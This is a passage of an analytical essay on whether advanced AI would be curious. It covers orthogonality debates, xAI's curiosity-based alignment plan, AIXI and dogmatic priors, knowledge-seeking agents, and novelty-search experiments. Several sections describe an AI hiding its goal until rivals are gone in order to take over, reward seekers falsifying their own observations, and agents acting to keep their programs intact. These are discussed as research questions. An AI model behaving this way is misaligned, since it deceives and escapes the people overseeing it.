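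*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026) develops this objection from the work of the philosopher Nick Land. Bostrom treats self-preservation, resources and greater intelligence as means to other goals. Land thinks that selection turns such means into ends, above all the pursuit of more intelligence. The essay argues that we shouldn't expect a machine that keeps improving itself to remain devoted to paperclips, though it accepts that a brilliant paperclip maker is possible and doesn't predict that intelligent machines will be kind to people.

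To stay devoted to paperclips, the machine would have to preserve its idea of a paperclip while its understanding of physics changed. It would also have to keep caring about paperclips after learning that this goal was an accident of training, and to hold off rivals that pursued general ability directly. The essay cites humans as evidence that goals change as intelligence grows, since an urge to explore the next valley has become an urge to map the cosmic microwave background.

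If this is right, the minds that win will value their own intelligence for its own sake. This resembles curiosity, but such a mind might ignore any fact that didn't make it more capable.

Making cubes would slow an AI's growth relative to its rivals. Suppose a rival grows by 10% a year, and the cube maker grows by only 9.9% because it uses a hundredth of its gains to make cubes. If they start out equal, the rival will be twice as large after about 760 years. But the cube maker could wait to make cubes until its rivals were gone, much as Yudkowsky's paperclip maker might gather resources for a long time before it made any paperclips. Until then, it could behave just like a rival that valued intelligence for its own sake, so competition would do little to favor one over the other.

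The essay grants that a paperclip maker could do science "for now", so its argument depends mainly on the difficulty of keeping the goal. Titanium cubes might be an easier goal to keep than paperclips, because every titanium atom has 22 protons, whereas "paperclip" is a loose human category.

Even if competition favoured other goals in the long run, the cube maker could escape it by becoming powerful enough to prevent any rival from appearing. The essay calls this possibility "the real crux" and replies that a sole ruler would still have to repair itself, control its descendants and watch for new threats. That seems right, but a cube maker could do all of this for the sake of cubes, so its need to keep exploring would give it no reason to start loving exploration.

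One commenter doubts that competition favours great intelligence. The commenter argues that ants are very successful, and that huge numbers of simple programs that copied themselves quickly might defeat a few clever ones. The reply in the same discussion is that ants aren't competing with people to rule the universe, and that people could change the ants' environment faster than ants could adapt.

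Land also imagines a different pill, which would make someone far more intelligent but might change their values in ways they couldn't foresee without taking it. He thinks refusing it means trusting something more than intelligence. The cube maker could treat the pill as a gamble. Suppose it would make three times as many cubes after taking the pill if it still wanted them, and none if it didn't. It should then take the pill if it thinks it has more than a one in three chance of keeping its goal.

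A cube maker might therefore lose its love of cubes by taking risks to become superintelligent. This possibility undermines the assumption that an AI's goals will stay fixed, but it doesn't show that the new goals would include a love of intelligence or discovery. The selection argument does make predictions, and *No Strong Orthogonality* accepts that the argument would lose support if, for example, increasingly capable models kept their literal training targets as their understanding of the world changed.

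### Whether a rational mind would find something better to want

Another objection is that a mind able to work out physics and mathematics should also be able to work out what is worth wanting. It would then see that making titanium cubes is not worth using a galaxy's resources, and it might see that understanding the universe is.

In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, the philosopher Leonard Dung answers the moral version of this objection. Dung accepts that a superintelligence might be better than anyone at saying what it ought to do and write excellent ethics papers. But it might not care, and if it wanted only paperclips, it would normally have no more reason to change its goal than the cube maker has to take the pill.

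Some philosophers accept *moral internalism*, the view that people who sincerely judge that they ought to do something must be motivated to do it. If they are right, and a superintelligence could know objective moral truths, it seems that it would have to act morally. Dung replies that internalism is a claim about what counts as a sincere moral judgement. If a machine said that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, an internalist would conclude that it hadn't really made a moral judgement, but it would still have killed everyone. Similarly, a machine might write a good essay on the value of knowledge and then go back to making cubes. We could deny that it had sincerely judged knowledge to be valuable, but it would still have no curiosity about the universe.

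People sometimes change their final goals after thinking about them, which is a difficulty for Dung. He suggests that our truly final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we don't revise. This is doubtful, since people also seem to value a religion, for example, for its own sake and later give it up.

He also argues that an AI's goals may come from a source separate from its reasoning. In reinforcement learning, a program learns to maximise a reward that its designers specify, and it can become extremely good at this even when the reward is pointless. Some programs trained on video games have learned to move in circles forever because this earned more reward than playing properly.

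Dung leaves open whether developers could train a machine to handle a wide range of real-world tasks using any reward they chose. If such broad ability required rewards that favoured exploration, highly capable AIs might all turn out somewhat curious. The link between capability and curiosity would then come from how people can train machines, and the orthogonality thesis, which concerns what is possible, could still be true.

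Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object to how Bostrom and others use the word "intelligence". The usual argument that AI could wipe out humanity combines the claim that a superintelligence would escape human control with the claim that intelligence can go with any goal. Müller and Cannon think the first claim requires *general* intelligence, like a person's but greater, while the second is true only of *instrumental* intelligence, which is skill at reaching a given goal. If so, the two claims can't be combined.

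A chess computer might realise that it would win more games if it controlled the electricity supply or killed its opponents. It has to look beyond the chessboard to realise this. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that can do that couldn't also consider whether winning at chess matters. They imagine AlphaGo+++, a vastly improved version of a program that plays the board game Go. It is supposed to be able to think that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that it could bribe its opponent, but not that some things are more important than winning. They find this limit arbitrary.

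Dung doesn't think the argument needs such a limit, which would be arbitrary. AlphaGo+++ may have both thoughts. It wants to win, so the thought about the bribe affects what it does, but it may never act on the thought that other things are more important. Müller and Cannon consider this reply and answer that moral insight without motivation needs its own defence. They also ask whether a superintelligence could have no motivation at all, and whether it would then be dangerous.

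They are right that people often take this step without arguing for it, though Dung gives an argument for it. They conclude only that the usual case for extinction fails, which is a weaker claim than that every superintelligence would abandon a silly goal.

### Building curiosity in

Even if intelligence doesn't bring curiosity with it, developers could try to build a curious AI. Musk proposed this when he launched xAI in 2023. Fortune reported him saying that the company would build an AI whose overarching purpose was "just trying to understand the universe". He preferred this to programming morality into an AI, which would raise the question of whose morality to use. He expected a maximally curious AI to favour humanity because, he argued, a world with people is more interesting than one without them.

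The blogger Scott Alexander responded in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023). He liked the idea of a curious AI but thought it would be unsafe. Many scientists are curious about fruit flies, he observed, and this is usually bad for the flies. A curious AI might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. It might also learn enough about happy people and move on, as scientists have done with colonies of happy rats. Or it might scan everyone and study simulations, which could take fewer resources than keeping people alive.

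Yudkowsky and Soares make a related objection in *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?* A superintelligence could use the matter in human bodies to build other minds, and for almost any set of tastes, some of those minds would be more fascinating than ours.

Alexander also doubted that anyone could reliably build such a machine. Suppose developers reward an AI whenever it seems curious, and it learns to uncover lost Mayan cities and send probes to the moons of Neptune. Its actual goal might be to know the position of every atom in the solar system. Once it was powerful enough, it could achieve this by destroying the solar system, which would leave nothing to be uncertain about. He noted that developers face the same problem with any other goal. He preferred an AI that follows orders, because its owner could tell it to be curious and later tell it to stop.

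Musk was still defending the idea in his February 2026 interview with Patel, who asked why a curious AI wouldn't find robots more interesting than people. Musk replied that eliminating humanity would make room for only a tiny increase in the number of identical robots, and that the AI would lose the chance to see how humanity develops. This answer is reasonable if the robots are all the same, but Patel pointed out that the AI could make a million different varieties. Musk claimed only that giving an AI this mission improves the odds, and he didn't expect people to stay in control of something vastly more intelligent than they are.

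SpaceX has since absorbed xAI, and the combined AI business is called SpaceXAI. xAI's *Our Mission* gives the mission as "Understand the Universe" and describes the company as building AI to accelerate human scientific discovery. SpaceXAI's *Understand the Universe* describes its AI assistant, Grok, as designed "to maximize truth and objectivity". Those aims don't require curiosity, since an assistant can answer truthfully without wanting to find anything out.

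In August 2026, Musk told SpaceX employees that Grok would train on the company's internal data. According to Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk Tells SpaceX Staff Grok Will Be Trained On Their Work* (2026), he said they should think of themselves as Grok's parents and that it would inherit their thoughts, ideas and beliefs. In 2023 he had objected that programming morality into an AI raises the question of whose morality to use, and training Grok on SpaceX's internal data is one way to answer it.

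The same month, SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor, which makes AI tools for programmers. *Not 'Used to Losing'* (Pearl, 2026) describes a report that Musk told Cursor's staff xAI had "fallen behind" and that he had bought their company to catch up. According to Știrile ProTV's *Elon Musk, predicție sumbră despre inteligența artificială*, he said in the same speech that people won't be able to control AI, so SpaceXAI should be the first to build technology that controls it automatically.

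Alexander wondered in 2023 how a maximally curious AI would help with office work. By August 2026, the company had launched Grok Bot, an agent that logs in to websites, drafts emails and writes code.

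## Ideal learning agents and how much they must explore

Mathematicians have described perfect learners exactly, although no real computer could run them. Their models define intelligence without reference to exploration. A perfect learner explores as a consequence of being intelligent, even if nobody tries to make it curious. How much it explores depends on what it believes at the start.

### A score that counts only results

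Legg and Hutter expressed their definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, as a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

The agent, π, is a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far. An environment, μ, responds to each action with an observation and a number called a reward. E is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. V is the agent's expected total reward in a given environment. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight. The agent's universal intelligence, Υ, is the weighted sum of V over all the environments in E.

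The formula has no term for exploration, so two agents that collect the same rewards in every environment get the same score, even if one tries every option and the other happens to guess right. But no agent can guess right in every environment, because many environments look identical at first and then reward different actions. A high score therefore still requires some exploration.

As with the levers, exploring helps only if the agent has time to use what it finds. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to get 0.9 points in every round with one that explores for 80 rounds, averaging 0.2 points, and then gets 1 point in every round. After 100 rounds, the first agent has about 90 points and the explorer has 36. The explorer catches up only after 640 rounds. The formula limits total reward, so no environment can keep giving reward at a steady rate forever, and one that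 gives most of its reward early will favour the first agent.

Legg and Hutter also describe a very complex environment that always gives the maximum reward. An agent that does nothing there scores as well as one that investigates all of it.

In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, a man lays twenty $10 notes on a table and asks "Yes or No?" about each. A player who answers yes gets the note. An intelligent player might try both answers a few times and then settle on yes, but in the thirteenth round the man shoots anyone who says yes. They still regard yes as the intelligent answer, because simpler explanations of the earlier rounds favour it. Their formula therefore gives simple environments more weight. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their focus on performance across many environments but rejects this preference for simplicity.

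### A perfect planner without curiosity

AIXI, Hutter's theoretical ideal learner, gets the highest possible score. It starts with a *prior*, a probability for each possible world before it has seen any evidence. AIXI gives some probability to every computable world, and more to those with shorter programs. After each observation, it raises the probability of the worlds where that observation was likely and lowers the others. It then considers every possible plan, works out how much reward each would bring in each world, and follows the plan with the highest average reward.

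AIXI has no curiosity and no separate rule for exploring. It explores when it expects the information to be worth more than what it gives up to get it. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI to many goals other than reward and shows how to remove rewards from the model altogether.

Such a planner can give up exploring even when its beliefs seem sensible. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example with two actions. The first always gives half a point. The second gives nothing until some unknown moment and 1 point each time from then on. The agent thinks there is a 50% chance that this moment will never come and a 25% chance that it has already come. Each reward counts for 10% less than the one before.

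Trying the second button at the start is worthwhile because it raises the agent's expected average from 0.5 to 0.5875. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that the button will ever give points is only 1 in 103. Another try would probably lose half a point and gain nothing, so the agent presses the first button forever. This is the right choice given its evidence, even if the second button starts giving points at step 101 and the agent never finds out.

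### A prior that forbids exploring

A bad prior does less harm to an agent that only makes predictions. *AIXIjs* (2017) notes that such an agent can overcome any bias in a prior of this kind with enough data. A weather forecaster sees tomorrow's weather whatever she predicted today. AIXI sees only the results of the actions it takes, so it may never see evidence against a mistaken belief about an action it doesn't take.

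Leike and Hutter (2015) construct a *dogmatic prior* in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. They start with any rule that a computer could follow, such as "stay in this room". Then they describe a world that behaves as the agent would otherwise expect while the agent obeys the rule, but gives it zero reward forever once it disobeys. The dogmatic prior assigns this world a very high probability.

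The agent could test the threat only by leaving the room, because the punishing world and the ordinary alternatives predict the same observations as long as it stays. If it never leaves, it will consider the threat as likely after a million steps as it did at the beginning.

Suppose we measure prospects on a scale from 0 to 1 and set the prior so that the agent always gives the punishing world a probability of about 99%. Leaving brings 0 in that world and at most 1 in any other, so its expected value is at most about 0.01. If the agent expects 0.02 from staying, it will stay, even if the corridor outside would have given it 1. It would leave only if the value it expected from staying in the room fell close to 0.

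Leike and Hutter show that a dogmatic AIXI could predict a string of zeros and ones less accurately than random guessing. If the rule it follows gets a third of the digits right, so does AIXI, while random guesses would get half. The intelligence score has a similar weakness because it depends on how we weight the environments. With a suitable weighting, an agent that does nothing can score as close as we like to the maximum.

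They also construct an *indifference prior* for an agent with a limited lifetime. It makes the agent expect the same rewards whatever it does, so its behaviour depends on how its program breaks ties. The agent wants reward as much as any other version of AIXI does, but its beliefs make it completely indifferent to exploring.

These priors are contrived, and Leike and Hutter call the programming languages behind them unnatural. The language for the indifference prior, for example, has no programs shorter than the number of steps in the agent's lifetime, and the result fails if the agent's life is extended while the language stays the same. But they know of no satisfactory test for whether a programming language is natural, and an earlier attempt to find one failed. The threat also doesn't work in some cases. Later punishment can't deter a digit-predicting agent that cares only about its next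 reward.

An ideal reasoner explores as much as its beliefs justify, which may be too little to discover that those beliefs are false. In *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, an online discussion of Cohen and colleagues' work, one contributor writes that how much such a reasoner explores "all depends on its prior". The claim that a perfectly rational mind must explore therefore requires assumptions about its starting beliefs as well as its goals.

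### Doing well in whatever world one is in

One response is to demand more of the agent. An agent is *asymptotically optimal* if, in any computable world, it eventually does about as well as possible from wherever it has ended up. The strong version of this standard requires that, with probability 1,

$$V^{*}_{\mu}(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_{<t}) \to 0$$

as the time t goes to infinity. Here h is everything that has happened before time t, V* is what the best possible plan could expect from that point on, and V with a π is what the agent can expect. Both are averages that give less weight to the distant future. The weak version requires only that the difference average out to zero over time, so the agent may go on making mistakes if they become rare enough.

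AIXI meets neither standard in general. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) suggests adding an exploration method such as Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a world at random according to its current probabilities and acts for a while as if that world were real. The real world always keeps some probability, so the agent keeps returning to it and testing what would work there. Another agent, BayesExp, explores in bursts whenever the amount it expects to learn exceeds a threshold that shrinks over time. Thompson sampling and BayesExp both meet the weak standard. In 2015, Leike and Hutter listed the strong standard as impossible, but Cohen and colleagues describe a later agent, Inq, that meets it if future rewards lose value at a steady rate.

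The standard measures an agent only from its present position. An agent trapped at the bottom of a pit meets the standard, because no plan could do better from there.

### A room with a dangerous door

Suppose a robot earns half a point each day it stays in its room. It can instead spend the day on a trip through a door, but the trip earns nothing and has a 1% chance of destroying the robot. The best plan is never to open the door, but the robot doesn't know this.

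The robot also can't rule out a world that behaves exactly like this one until the tenth trip and then gives 1 point a day forever. If it were in that world and stopped after nine trips, it would earn half of what it could and fail to be asymptotically optimal. To meet the standard in every world, it has to make the tenth trip. The same is true of the eleventh trip and the thousandth. It can wait longer and longer between trips, but it can never stop making them. It has about a 37% chance of surviving 100 trips and less than a 1% chance of surviving 500, so sooner or later a trip will destroy it.

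Cohen and colleagues prove more generally that, for any event the agent could cause, including its own destruction, either the event happens or the agent eventually loses the ability to cause it. They call an agent that can no longer destroy itself *incapacitated*, because a person or an autopilot could lose this ability only by losing many others. For example, a mental hospital may have to take away a patient's pens.

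The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The agent can't rule out any computable world in advance, and its life has no restarts and no fixed end.
- The real world offers no way to get nearly maximal rewards forever. Otherwise, an agent that found one could stop looking.
- For destruction to count as accessible, some recognisable situation must keep recurring in which a fixed plan would destroy the agent within a set number of steps, with at least some fixed probability. For weakly optimal agents, the situation must also recur often enough to make up a lasting share of the agent's time.

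The last condition makes the result less bleak than it sounds. Suppose the robot improves its armour, so that the risk is 1/4 on the first trip, 1/9 on the second, 1/16 on the third and so on. It has an even chance of surviving infinitely many trips. Under the theorem's definitions, its destruction has become inaccessible, which would make the robot incapacitated, although it has only become safer. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that an event can become inaccessible without any real loss of ability.

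The theorem covers any event, including travel. If the robot could always set out for the nearest star with at least some fixed chance of arriving, an asymptotically optimal robot would eventually get there, unless it was destroyed or lost the ability first. This comes close to a proof of the universe claim, but only for asymptotically optimal agents, and Cohen and colleagues consider asymptotic optimality undesirable. It seems reasonable to them for AIXI to stop exploring when the risk is too great. As a child, one of them wondered whether he could fly by jumping from high enough, but he never tried it, although it bothered him that he might be missing a great deal.

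### Letting someone else take the risks

Cohen and colleagues propose a more modest agent, Mentee, which explores by letting a mentor choose its actions. The more it expects to learn from the mentor, the more likely it is to defer. They prove that Mentee eventually does at least as well as its mentor, and that its chance of deferring falls to zero, provided it doesn't plan further and further ahead over time.

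Mentee was tested on a ten-by-ten grid containing reward dispensers and inescapable traps. Its mentor had the traps' locations and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Mentee handed over control on about 7% of steps and earned more reward than either its mentor or three asymptotically optimal agents. Those three agents explored until they fell into traps. Mentee is as safe as its mentor when exploring, but it could still make a fatal mistake when acting on its own.

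*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) proves a related result for an agent that asks a mentor for help in unfamiliar situations. The agent's average shortfall in reward and the share of steps on which it asks for help both shrink towards zero, even when some mistakes are permanent.

Cohen and colleagues compare this to childhood. Parents try to arrange a child's surroundings so that she may break an arm but not her neck, and by the time she is on her own, she should know which risks not to take. A learner with good parents can get by without exploring as dangerously on its own.

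### Agents that want information

In the models so far, agents explore only to gain reward. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) describes an agent whose goal is to explore its whole world as well as possible. It needs no teacher to give it rewards.

Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017) explain in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* that a knowledge-seeking agent differs from AIXI only in its utility function, the rule that scores outcomes. The same planner can therefore produce curious or incurious behavior, depending on the utility function. This illustrates the orthogonality thesis mathematically, at least for agents with unlimited computing power.

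In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), an interview by the AI risk research institute MIRI, Orseau says that "exploration is exploitation" for a knowledge-seeking agent, so it never has to choose between exploring and using what it knows to get something else.

The 2011 agent looks for observations it considers improbable. This works in a world without chance, but in a random one the agent might watch a badly tuned television forever. Suppose the screen shows one of 1,024 equally likely patterns every second. Each pattern carries 10 bits of surprise, even if the agent knows the patterns are random. Opening a box that is equally likely to hold a red or a blue ball gives only 1 bit, so the agent prefers the television.

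*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau et al., 2013) replaced surprise with information gain, which is the agent's uncertainty about which world it is in before an observation, minus its uncertainty afterwards. In the example, the television now yields no information, because another random pattern doesn't change the agent's beliefs about how the world works. The box yields 1 bit when the agent first opens it and nothing after that.

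Orseau et al. show that this agent avoids inescapable traps, which would leave it with nothing more to learn. It also learns to predict the consequences of actions it doesn't take, which AIXI may never do. But even a perfect knowledge seeker can run out of things to learn. If it starts with 100 bits of uncertainty about which world it is in, it can't expect to gain more than 100 bits of information, however long it runs.

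### Agents that could deceive themselves

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), ask what different ideal agents would do if they could falsify their own observations. They imagine that each agent sees the world through a *delusion box*, which it can program to change whatever it sees. They argue informally for their conclusions and give proofs only where they could.

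| Agent | What it wants | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward seeker | A high reward signal | Sets the signal to its maximum |
| Goal seeker | Observations that satisfy its goal | Produces those observations |
| Prediction seeker | To predict its next observation correctly | Makes every observation predictable |
| Knowledge seeker | To rule out as many possible worlds as it can | Doesn't use it consistently |

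The reward seeker will use the box even if it isn't certain that the box exists. If it expects an average reward of 0.5 without the box, being two-thirds sure is enough. The knowledge seeker has little use for the box because it can't learn anything new from observations it has written itself. Orseau later said in the MIRI interview that knowledge might be the only non-trivial goal that an agent can't fake in this way, though he wasn't sure.

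The goal seeker has this weakness partly because Ring and Orseau define its goal only in terms of what it observes. An agent that wanted to see titanium cubes could show itself pictures of them. The pictures wouldn't help a machine that wanted the cubes to exist, though it may be much harder to give a machine such a goal.

Ring and Orseau then let the world change the agent's program, so that the agent can in effect die. Under some simplifying conditions, the best possible reward seeker behaves just like an agent whose only goal is to keep its program intact. It already gets all the reward it could want from the box, so it only has to stop anyone from taking the box away. It would have reason to learn about threats, but Ring and Orseau argue that an agent that wants only to survive will stop exploring in some worlds. If an action has damaged its program often enough, it will never try that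 action again, even if the action has since become harmless.

The prediction seeker has a harder choice, because it needs to observe the real world to detect threats but may fail to predict what it observes. The knowledge seeker also tries to survive, since it can't learn if something destroys its program, and this makes it more cautious.

Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge seeker may be the best basis for a general AI because it stays interested in the real world. Their comparison supports this only with regard to self-deception, and it doesn't address Alexander's worry about what a curious AI might do to people.

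### Why a knowledge seeker might stay at home

Even an agent that wants only information has no particular reason to travel. It values an observation by how much it would change the agent's beliefs, regardless of distance. If the agent is certain what it would find in the next galaxy, going there would teach it nothing. It may learn more from a microscope, or from a telescope that collects light already arriving from distant objects.

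Ring and Orseau's knowledge seeker tries to maximize how much it will know a fixed number of steps from now. Suppose it can learn 1 bit a day at home, or travel for 1,000 days, learning nothing on the way, and then learn 3 bits a day. If it looks 1,200 days ahead, it expects 1,200 bits from staying and only 600 from going, so it stays. If it looks 3,000 days ahead, it expects 3,000 bits from staying and 6,000 from going, so it leaves at once. The two plans yield the same number of bits if it looks 1,500 days ahead.

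The agent that looks 1,200 days ahead would also leave if it had so little left to learn at home that its laboratory yielded less than half a bit a day. A faster ship could lead it to leave sooner, while a serious risk of dying on the way could keep it at home.

An agent may be unable to work out some facts about a distant planet, such as the shapes of its fossils, from what it can observe at home. If it wanted to know them, it would have to go there or send a probe. A probe would be enough if it could report everything the agent wanted to know.

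## Programs rewarded for novelty

The perfect knowledge seeker exists only in mathematics, but since 1990 computer scientists have built cruder programs that are rewarded for encountering something new. Some of these have solved problems that programs working directly towards a goal failed to solve. They are the best experimental evidence that an interest in novelty can lead to solutions that pursuing a goal can't.

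### A maze with misleading dead ends

In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) evolved small neural networks that steer a simulated robot through a maze. The robot senses nearby walls and the rough direction of the exit. The usual way to evolve a good network is to score each one by how close its robot finishes to the exit, copy the best ones with small random changes, and repeat. This works badly when dead ends run close to the exit. A network whose robot gets partway along the correct but roundabout route may score worse than one whose robot is stuck in a dead end, so the better network is rarely copied.

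Lehman and Stanley's alternative, *novelty search*, ignores how close the robot gets:

1. Each network steers the robot for a fixed time, and the program records where the robot stops.
2. The program compares this spot with the spots where other robots stopped, including an archive of unusual ones from earlier in the search.
3. The network's score is the average distance to the nearest of these spots.
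4. The program copies the highest-scoring networks with small changes, which sometimes add a neuron or a connection.
5. If a spot is novel enough, it goes into the archive, so another robot that stops there will earn little.

In symbols, the score of a stopping place x is

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{dist}(x, \mu_i),$$

where the μs are its k nearest neighbours. In the maze, "dist" is the squared distance. Suppose k is 2. A robot that stops 3 and 5 units from its nearest neighbours scores 17, the average of 9 and 25. One that stops in a crowded dead end, 1 unit from each neighbour, scores 1. The program checks whether a robot has reached the exit only so that it knows when to stop searching.

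Lehman and Stanley compared novelty search with search guided by distance to the exit and, in two mazes, with copying networks at random.

| Maze | Novelty search | Distance to the exit | Random copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs solved | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | not tried |

In the hard maze, aiming for the exit was no better than chance. Even in the medium maze, it took about three times as many attempts as novelty search. Novelty search also did better at evolving a two-legged walking robot. At first, novelty search rewards robots for falling over in new ways, but once they have tried the easy falls, they have to stay upright for a while to do anything new. Its walkers covered 4.04 metres on average, compared with 2.88 metres for those selected for distance.

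These results show that one way of pursuing a goal can fail badly. The distance score counts any finish farther from the exit as worse. A person who wanted to leave the maze would back out of a dead end while still wanting to leave.

Novelty search also depends on someone deciding which differences count. Lehman and Stanley counted only where a robot stopped, which suits a maze. When they counted only its distance from the exit, so that robots in opposite corners could count as the same, novelty search solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs. It did even worse when they removed two outer walls, because a robot could then be novel by wandering into the empty space outside in a slightly different direction from the others, without getting any better at solving mazes. The universe is probably more like this open maze than the closed one, since it contains endless things that are new but useless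 for a given goal.

### Paying a program to be surprised

Novelty search compares many robots after each has finished, whereas a *novelty reward* goes to a single program while it learns, usually on top of any reward for its task. *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) describes Schmidhuber's first version, which has two parts. One predicts what the program will observe next, and the other chooses actions and earns a reward when the prediction is wrong. As the predictions improve, the reward shrinks, and the program turns to something it can't yet predict.

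He had already noticed that this program, like Orseau's 2011 agent with its badly tuned television, would get stuck watching anything random, so he rewarded improvement instead of error. Suppose a program is wrong about a coin toss half the time, however long it watches, while its error rate for a blinking light falls from 50% to 30% and then to 10%. A program rewarded for error would end up watching the coin, but one rewarded for improvement would get no reward from the coin and would watch the light until it had learned the pattern. In a small, partly random test world, the new program's model improved up to ten times faster than with random exploration.

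Improvement is hard to measure in a complicated world, so later researchers looked for other solutions. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, consider an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. It can't predict every leaf, and the leaves don't matter to it. They therefore trained a network to look at the views before and after an action and guess which action the agent had taken. This network has no reason to represent the leaves, which reveal nothing about the action. A second network predicts the next view in the first one's simplified terms, and the agent's reward is

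$$r_t = \frac{\eta}{2}\,\lVert \hat{\phi}(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_{t+1}) \rVert^2,$$

where φ is the simplified description of what the agent sees next, φ with a hat is the prediction, and η sets the size of the reward. With no other reward, the agent got through much of the first level of *Super Mario Bros*.

*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) extended the experiment to 54 simulated environments, most of them Atari games. Agents that never saw the score beat random play in at least 70% of the Atari games. When curious agents controlled both paddles in *Pong*, their rallies grew so long that they broke the game's software. The agents received no penalty for dying, so death was "to be avoided only if it is boring". They did avoid it, because dying sent them back to the start of the game, which they already knew well.

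The researchers suggest that the programs succeeded because game designers arrange their worlds so that players who look for new things also score points. Nobody arranged the asteroid belt that way, so this success is limited evidence of how such programs would do there.

The strongest result in the study comes from a maze of nine rooms with a single reward at the far end. Agents trained with only that reward never found it, so they had nothing to learn from. Agents also rewarded for novelty typically learned to reach it every time.

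### Montezuma's Revenge

*Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which a player collects keys and avoids traps in a pyramid, became the standard test of such methods because its rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) used a simple novelty reward. A network with random, fixed connections turns each screen into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to reproduce those numbers for the screens the agent visits. The second network's error is low for familiar screens and high for unfamiliar ones, so it measures novelty.

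| Player | Average score |
|---|---|
| Agent with random network distillation | 8,152 |
| Average human | 4,753 |
| Best earlier program without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state | 3,700 |
| Same learning method without a novelty reward | 2,497 |
| Agent rewarded for errors in predicting what comes next | 400 |

Later programs have beaten these scores. In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57, which combines novelty rewards with the game's own score, became the first program to beat the standard human score on all 57 games in the usual Atari collection. A year later, a team that included Lehman and Stanley published Go-Explore, which averaged more than 40,000 points in *Montezuma's Revenge*. Go-Explore keeps an archive of places it has reached, returns to one of them, and explores from there. Researchers still use the 2018 method, however, for example in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning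 Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (2024).

The 2018 agent also showed that a novelty reward doesn't easily produce long-term planning. The first level has four keys and six doors, and each key works only once, so a player has to leave two easier doors shut to get through the last two. The agent rarely did so, because opening a nearby door brought an immediate reward and saving a key brought too little. Burda and colleagues conclude that their method handles short-term choices, such as whether to touch an object, but not long-term plans.

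### The agent that watches noise

The attraction to randomness that Schmidhuber noticed is now called the *noisy TV problem*. In the nine-room maze, the researchers added a television that showed a random picture whenever the agent changed the channel. The agents then learned far more slowly, though some eventually reached the goal. Pathak's method for ignoring leaves doesn't help, because the agent's own action changes the picture. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) describes a series of attempted solutions. Counting how often the agent has visited each situation works in small grid worlds, but larger ones have too many situations to count.

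An agent can fall into this trap without a television. The agent that scored 400 in *Montezuma's Revenge* ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. The game sometimes repeated the agent's last action at random, so an agent at the boundary couldn't predict which room it would be in next, and it kept receiving the reward for novelty.

Random network distillation was supposed to avoid this, because the numbers that the second network has to reproduce don't depend on chance. But each new pattern of noise is still new to the network. *Beyond Surprise* (2023) tested the method with a television that the agent could watch from anywhere in a maze, and found that the television attracted the agent more than anything else did. Even without a television, once the 2018 agent had collected the rewards it knew how to get, it kept jumping back and forth over a moving skull, perhaps because such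 dangerous moments were rare in its experience.

So a drive for novelty is not a drive to understand the world. Rewarding improvement comes closer, as does rewarding the information gain that Orseau's theoretical agents seek, but improvement remains hard to estimate. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026), co-written by Schmidhuber, describes a recent system called WorldLLM. Plain prediction error worked best in that system, and a reward for improvement did worse because improvement was hard to estimate.

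### The dark room

An agent that wanted to avoid surprise would have the opposite problem. The neuroscientist Karl Friston has proposed that living things act to keep surprise low over the long run. Critics have replied that a creature following this rule should find a dark, empty room and stay there, since nothing unexpected would happen.

Friston, the computer scientist Christopher Thornton and the philosopher Andy Clark answered this *dark room problem* in 2012. They argued that surprise depends on what a creature expects. A creature that evolved in caves might stay in the room, but evolution has given most animals a model of the world in which they move around, see things and eat. Suppose an animal's model gives a probability of 1/2 to an ordinary hour of foraging and 1/1,024 to an hour spent hungry in the dark. The hour of foraging carries 1 bit of surprise and the hour in the dark carries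 10, so the animal should leave the room, even though it can predict every detail of what it will see there.

This answer explains why the theory doesn't predict that people will sit in dark rooms by building the animal's needs into its expectations, which serve as goals do in other theories. An engineer could build a machine that expected darkness and silence, and the same rule would keep it in the room. Later versions of Friston's theory give explicit weight to resolving uncertainty, but that also affects behavior only when the agent is uncertain about something. The answer therefore gives no reason to think that every intelligent agent would explore.

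### Whether superhuman AI needs open-ended search

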